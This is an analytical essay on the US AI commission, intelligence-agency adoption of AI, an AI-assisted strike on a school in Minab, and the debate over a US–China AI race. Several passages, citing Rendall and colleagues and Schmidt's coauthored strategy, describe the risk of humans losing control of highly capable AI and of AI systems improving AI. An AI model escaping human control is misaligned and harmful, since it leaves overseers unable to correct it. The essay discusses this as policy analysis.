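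Clearances created what he called a "Catch 22". Agencies need outside experts to judge new technology, but those experts need clearances to learn what the agency's problem is. Experts who already have clearances tend not to work on the newest products. Sales executives told Sinai that companies typically waited 18 to 36 months for a first purchase after being introduced to an agency's testing process. He also wrote that he had seen cases in which In-Q-Tel "inadvertently created a bottleneck" or steered an agency's interest back into an existing work program.

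Sinai and Darby both had an interest in the matter. Sinai's firm's companies compete with the integrators, and the agencies were customers of Darby's firm. Sinai's explanation is still the stronger one, because even a young, bold official who stayed in her post for ten years would have to deal with the same contractors and the same wait for clearances.

The commissioners agreed with Sinai about clearances, writing in the draft that none of their intelligence recommendations would be effective without substantial reform of the process. They also warned that contractors have an incentive to fulfill their contracts rather than improve the whole system.

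The subcommittee that had heard both men published its own conclusions later in 2020, in the House Intelligence Committee's *Rightly Scaled, Carefully Open, Infinitely Agile*. The subcommittee's members thanked Darby and the other witnesses and described a culture that "often punishes risk". They accepted that Congress was partly to blame, because it rebukes agencies in public when programs fail. They also reported that the average time to process a Top Secret clearance had already fallen from 411 days to 79. To shorten the wait further, they suggested letting technical recruits start on unclassified work.

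### Biological data and a technology council

Darby spoke as a commissioner in the December 2020 Eye on AI podcast episode *Biodata as an instrument of National Power*. The host, Craig Smith, also worked for the commission and had invited him to explain its latest recommendations. Darby therefore spent much of the interview explaining the commission's position, though in places he gave his own opinion.

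Biodata is genetic and other biological data that organizations can collect in large amounts and analyze with AI. The commission wanted the government to treat it as a source of national power. Darby explained that scientists could now edit living things much as programmers edit code, and that AI learns more from large and varied data sets. A country with more biodata might therefore be first to develop important drugs, and could withhold them from other countries.

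Darby's main concern was BGI, the Beijing Genomics Institute, which he called China's national champion in gene sequencing. It collected data in China and abroad, and the pandemic had given it a reason to open facilities around the world. He said that Chinese law required BGI to share data with the security services, and that there was some evidence that it worked with the military. But he called its work "opaque to us" and said the company might be serving the government unwittingly. He described what BGI could do for the Chinese state but gave no example of the state misusing its data.

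Darby thought that China had DNA data on 700 million Chinese men, roughly the country's entire male population. That figure is more plausible as the number of people a database was meant to cover than as the number who had given samples.

Darby also spoke about engineered pathogens. COVID-19 had shown how much damage a natural disease could do, and he asked what would happen if someone designed one to be lethal. He said this kept him up at night "much more even than the nuclear threat". It is his clearest statement on catastrophic risk, and it concerns people misusing biology and AI rather than AI systems escaping human control.

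He didn't estimate how likely such an attack was, explain what part AI would play in it, or connect it closely to BGI. A large collection of human genomes could help a company find new drugs, but he didn't say how it would help anyone make a deadlier virus. He wanted the national biodefense strategy to cover threats that AI could enable, and he called for transparency and standards, but he proposed no particular limits on laboratories or AI tools.

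The recommendation closest to Darby's views was for a technology council under the Vice President. He said the country had a national security policy and an economic policy but no technology policy, because several White House bodies each handled part of it. The council, led by a new assistant to the President, would bring those bodies together. In the final summary, it is called the Technology Competitiveness Council, and its job is to write a national technology strategy, which Darby had asked Congress for in February.

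Smith pointed out that an earlier White House technology council had lost the industry's interest, and asked how a new one could be kept out of party politics. Darby replied that Washington gets things done at the executive level, and that a council under the Vice President had worked for space policy. He said it would be up to the Vice President to include people with different political views. This relies on the good will of one politician. Reif later proposed a corporation whose board members serve fixed terms, which is a more serious attempt to solve the problem.

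### What became of the plan

Congress adopted some of the commission's recommendations in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, before the commission published its final report. In 2022 it passed the CHIPS Act to support chip factories, though the commission was only partly responsible for this. Darby had said in the podcast that the commission preferred a 40% tax credit to paying for a factory with public money, and that the incentives in an existing Senate bill "would do the trick". The CHIPS Act provided direct subsidies as well as a tax credit.

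The agencies have put parts of chapter 5 into practice. William Burns, the CIA's director from 2021 to 2025, created a mission center for technology and appointed the agency's first chief technology officer, according to The Cipher Brief's *How Does the Intelligence Community Adapt in the Age of AI*. The commission had wanted every agency to have this kind of leadership.

Work with open sources has changed the most. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* describes OSIRIS, a CIA system that uses large language models to summarize huge amounts of public material and lets analysts ask questions through a chatbot. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, has described AI as a "co-worker" for analysts. Progress is uneven. AI is better suited to satellite images, intercepted signals and open sources than to secret work with human sources, which supplies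 much less data and has results that are much harder to measure.

It is harder to say whether the agencies were "AI-ready" by 2025, because the commission set no test that an outsider could apply. Shortly before the deadline, Axios' *"Top secret" is no longer the key to good intel in an AI world* (2024) reported a warning from Schmidt's think tank that the agencies still risked "surprise, intelligence failure" and a loss of importance unless they embraced AI. Ewbank (2024), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, wrote that the CIA and the other agencies had to reach an advanced level of AI or risk becoming obsolete.

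The broader planning was also unfinished. In its *Memo to the President for Intelligence* (2025), Schmidt's think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, asked the next Director of National Intelligence to order an assessment of which new technologies would matter most to the country. Darby and Sewall had proposed such a "net assessment" four years earlier.

### Speed and the strike on Minab

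The commissioners knew that agencies could adopt AI too hastily, and borrowed a basketball coach's advice to "be quick, but don't hurry". They also wanted intelligence and military systems to exchange data automatically and at machine speed. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, the US military used its Maven system, which Palantir supplies, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

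One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) recounts press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

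The cause therefore remains in dispute, and old information can lead to a deadly mistake even without AI. But if the reports are right, the strike exposes a weakness in a plan that relies on speed. Software can process an old record about a building as quickly as a new one, and faster processing leaves people less time to notice that a record is out of date. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a human makes the final decision, as The Next Web reported in June 2026. Human control protects people on the ground only if the person deciding has current information and enough time to question the target.

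## Whether the competition in AI is a race

In the race framing, AI development by the United States and China is a contest that only one side can win. The strongest version is that the first country to build a sufficiently advanced AI gains a lead that the other can never close. The Trump administration called its July 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race", and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticizes the plan for assuming a single finish line and a single winner.

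The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence used similar language in 2021. The commissioners wanted the country to "win the AI era" and wrote that advances in AI "confer significant first-mover advantages" because they build on themselves. In the opening letter of the commission's report, Eric Schmidt and the vice chair, Robert Work, wrote that America "must win the AI competition" with China. But the commissioners wrote that the race for AI supremacy was "not like the space race to the moon". They did not explain in the letter or the executive summary how large a first mover's advantage would be or how long it would last.

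Darby also described a contest, saying in his 2020 testimony that a battle for "technical supremacy" would largely determine the "winners and losers in great power competition" over the next 50 years. The contest he described covers many technologies besides AI and has no single finish line, and the stakes include influence over the "norms and values" people live by. He also thought that any leader could fall behind. He reminded the subcommittee of technology companies that had once seemed unbeatable, including two he had worked for, Digital Equipment Corporation and Nortel (formerly Northern Telecom).

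### Whether racing makes AI less safe

Careful testing takes time, so a developer who skips it may get ahead. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that a race, or even talk of one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. Their paper came out in February 2018, before Congress created the commission.

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and testing a new model properly takes two months. The company can finish the tests and still release first. If its lead is only one month, the same tests put it behind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that racing also encourages secrecy, takes time and money away from safety research, and makes it harder for the United States and China to work on safety together. Even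 if most developers are careful, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody. Rendall et al. most fear that people will lose control of AI far more capable than themselves, a danger that Darby's testimony does not mention.

The same example can support racing, since the company with the longer lead would have time for the tests. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leading country can use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if the American government wants to use its lead that way and China doesn't attack to prevent the United States from winning. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligent AI would be safe. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also questions whether the winner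 could completely dominate the losers. If it couldn't, there would be less reason to take the risk of racing.

The commission did propose some cooperation with rivals. It wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It also proposed international standards for testing AI weapons and talks with competitors about how AI might make a crisis more dangerous.

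One part of this happened in 2024, when President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalls the agreement in an essay for *Foreign Affairs* (Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*). The agreement shows that competing governments can still agree on a limit. But these proposals concerned weapons and military crises, and they would do little to stop a company from releasing a powerful civilian model too soon.

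### Why "arms race" is a poor description

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, argued in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) that talk of an "AI arms race" rests on a mistaken view of the risks and creates new ones. He worried less about a country falling behind than about it rushing unsafe systems into use. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) argues that AI has more in common with electricity than with battleships or nuclear weapons, because it is software with many civilian and military uses. The article predicts many arms races among many countries, rather than one between the United States and China.

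Military spending alone doesn't look much like an arms race either. The Pentagon's request for AI more than doubled from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The 2024 request was still only about 0.2% of a defense budget of more than $800 billion. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has even let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to China under certain conditions.

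It is also unclear whether China has the same goal. Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley think the race is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Transformer reports that China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI. It aims to spread AI through industry and strengthen the economy. In the five-year plan it released in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" toward general AI, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power for a single project. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

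But China is certainly competing. Williams (2025) quotes Xi's description of the struggle over technology as the "front line and main battlefield of international competition". China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Public plans are also limited evidence, because a government could keep its most ambitious project secret. The commissioners had good reason to take China's ambitions seriously, but less reason to think that both countries had the same goal.

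The word "race" fits the AI companies better than it fits the US and China. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper describes two AI races, one between the superpowers and one between about five companies, or perhaps only two. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the US-China race largely a fiction and says the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and racing each other.

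### Inventing AI and putting it to use

Sullivan calls the idea of a race to a finish line "misleading and counterproductive" because the contest "has no end date". He thinks Americans concentrated on breakthroughs and assumed that economic and military power would follow, while China concentrated on making and using things. He draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technology spreads. A country becomes more productive only when businesses and government agencies adopt its inventions, and Sullivan writes that the Soviet Union failed at this during the Cold War.

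Darby would probably have agreed with much of this. He worried about American research that never became a product, and about Chinese systems spreading through other countries' networks. Sullivan describes the same pattern and adds that China offers cheap loans to pay for these systems. Rafael Reif wrote in Foreign Affairs in April 2026 that China is far ahead in making and deploying batteries, wireless equipment and humanoid robots. The objection is a bigger problem for the commission's claim about first-mover advantages, although the commissioners also wanted government agencies to adopt AI quickly.

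Being first could still matter more for AI than it did for electricity if AI helps build better AI. A small lead might then grow quickly, and Rendall and colleagues see early signs of this in the work that AI coding agents already do for AI developers. But Arbel and Tokson argued in Lawfare in May 2026 that rivals quickly copy AI knowledge. Rivals have less to copy if a company keeps its best model for its own researchers, so a lead might last longest when AI is improving itself fastest.

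Sullivan still wants the United States to gain the advantage, and he defends export controls on advanced chips. He is also criticizing thinking that was common in his own administration. Axios reported in January 2025, after interviewing Biden's senior officials, that every move on AI "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

### Who gains from talk of a race

Transformer calls the commission "stacked with industry insiders". As with In-Q-Tel's trustees, the people who knew the field best often had something to gain. Among Darby's fellow commissioners, Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud business. All four companies sell cloud computing, and the commission recommended a national research infrastructure that would include it. It also wanted the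 government to spend $32 billion a year on non-defense AI research by 2026. Darby's own firm depended on public money for new technology.

The companies have also cited competition with China when asking for money. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

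Others have cited competition with China to oppose regulation. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, though he gave a different reason. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls giving up regulation to gain a lead in AI a "Regulation Sacrifice" and cites Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted America to "outrace" China instead of adopting European-style rules.

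The commission at first did much of its work in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued for the commission's records in 2019. That December, Judge Trevor McFadden of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the commission was a government agency and had to comply with the Freedom of Information Act. In June 2020 he ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act also applied, so the commission had to open its meetings and publish its working papers. He did not decide whether any commissioner had acted out of self-interest.

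The best defense of the commission is that Congress needed advice from people who understood the technology, and that advice can be sound even when the adviser profits from it. The country did depend on foreign factories for advanced chips, regardless of who would gain from fixing that. Technology companies also disagree with each other about export controls. The commission recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and Anthropic has called for tighter controls on China, but Nvidia has called export controls "misguided". Transformer has an interest of its own. It discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, backed several of the think tanks in its story and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

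Sullivan, like Rendall and colleagues, criticizes the general idea of a race, not the commission. None of them mentions Darby, and neither does Transformer.

### What the signs of Chinese strength predicted

In their 2021 essay, Darby and Sewall pointed to several signs that China was strong in AI. They wrote that China had overtaken the United States in the number of AI papers and that Chinese companies had huge amounts of data about their users. They named Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, the drone maker DJI and SenseTime. Pérez (2021), in *The Innovation Wars. America's Eroding Technological Advantage*, gives a detailed summary of the essay in Spanish.

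China has stayed close to the front, as these signs suggested. In late 2026 the best American models are still ahead, but only by some months, and Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Johannes Späth writes in *The Great AI Game*, published in July 2026 by the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, that open-source models regularly catch up with the leading ones within a few months. This doesn't directly measure the gap between the two countries, since some open models come from elsewhere. Comparisons of public models may also understate the American lead. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than the ones they have released.

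The essay was less successful at showing where Chinese strength would come from. SenseTime had seemed an obvious choice. A Belfer Center paper lists it among the five companies that Xi chose as national champions in AI, and the United States put it on a trade blacklist in October 2019, according to The Wire China's *Banned But Not Broken* (2020). But Transformer lists DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba as the Chinese companies that want to build AGI, and of these the essay mentioned only Alibaba. Data about shoppers and faces in the street probably helped less than Darby and Sewall expected, because large language models learn mostly from text, much of which companies in either country can collect from the internet.

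Paper counts were a poor guide to who would lead. China publishes the most AI papers, but American work dominates among the most cited, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). Emily Weinstein of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that a country can publish many papers without being able to sell the technology. Starrs reports in *Will China win the AI race* that the ten most valuable publicly traded AI companies in November 2025 were all American, and that China had four of the top 50. That list leaves out private companies such as DeepSeek.

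The commissioners warned in 2021 that China could take the lead within a decade if trends did not change. That decade has about four years left. Trends did change in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Sullivan considers these controls one of America's most decisive advantages. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) casts doubt on this, citing reports of widespread smuggling and the growing importance of efficient algorithms, which let developers do more with fewer chips. Darby and Sewall also had doubts about defensive measures, writing that export restrictions could hurt American companies and did nothing to promote innovation.

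### Whether rivals can slow down together

Eric Schmidt, who chaired the commission, wrote in 2021 that America had to win the competition in AI, but by 2025 he was warning that trying to win could be disastrous for everyone. That year he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. They warned that a race could "push officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control", and compared a race between several powers to "global Russian roulette". That January, Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Schmidt still favours competing, and the strategy calls for more American chipmaking.

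In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. These men run competing companies, so their agreement is some evidence that rivals can favor restraint. Trump responded that month by insisting that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

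Amodei set out a more detailed plan in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would write rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable because established companies can afford compliance more easily than startups.

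The waiting period is short enough that the United States could probably adopt it alone. One wait would fit within a six-month lead over China, but three would take six to nine months in total and could use up the whole lead. Chinese developers might also slow down if they depend on copying what American companies release, but that is too uncertain to rely on. Over several generations of models, the plan would be much safer for the United States if China adopted something similar.

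In the spring of 2026, the US and Chinese governments were considering official discussions on AI, led on the American side by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Transformer. Zhang (2026) expected AI and chips to be at the center of the bargaining when Trump and Xi met. But calling the competition a race can make agreements on AI harder to reach. The US action plan came out in July 2025, during an AI conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant there said that its first line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.
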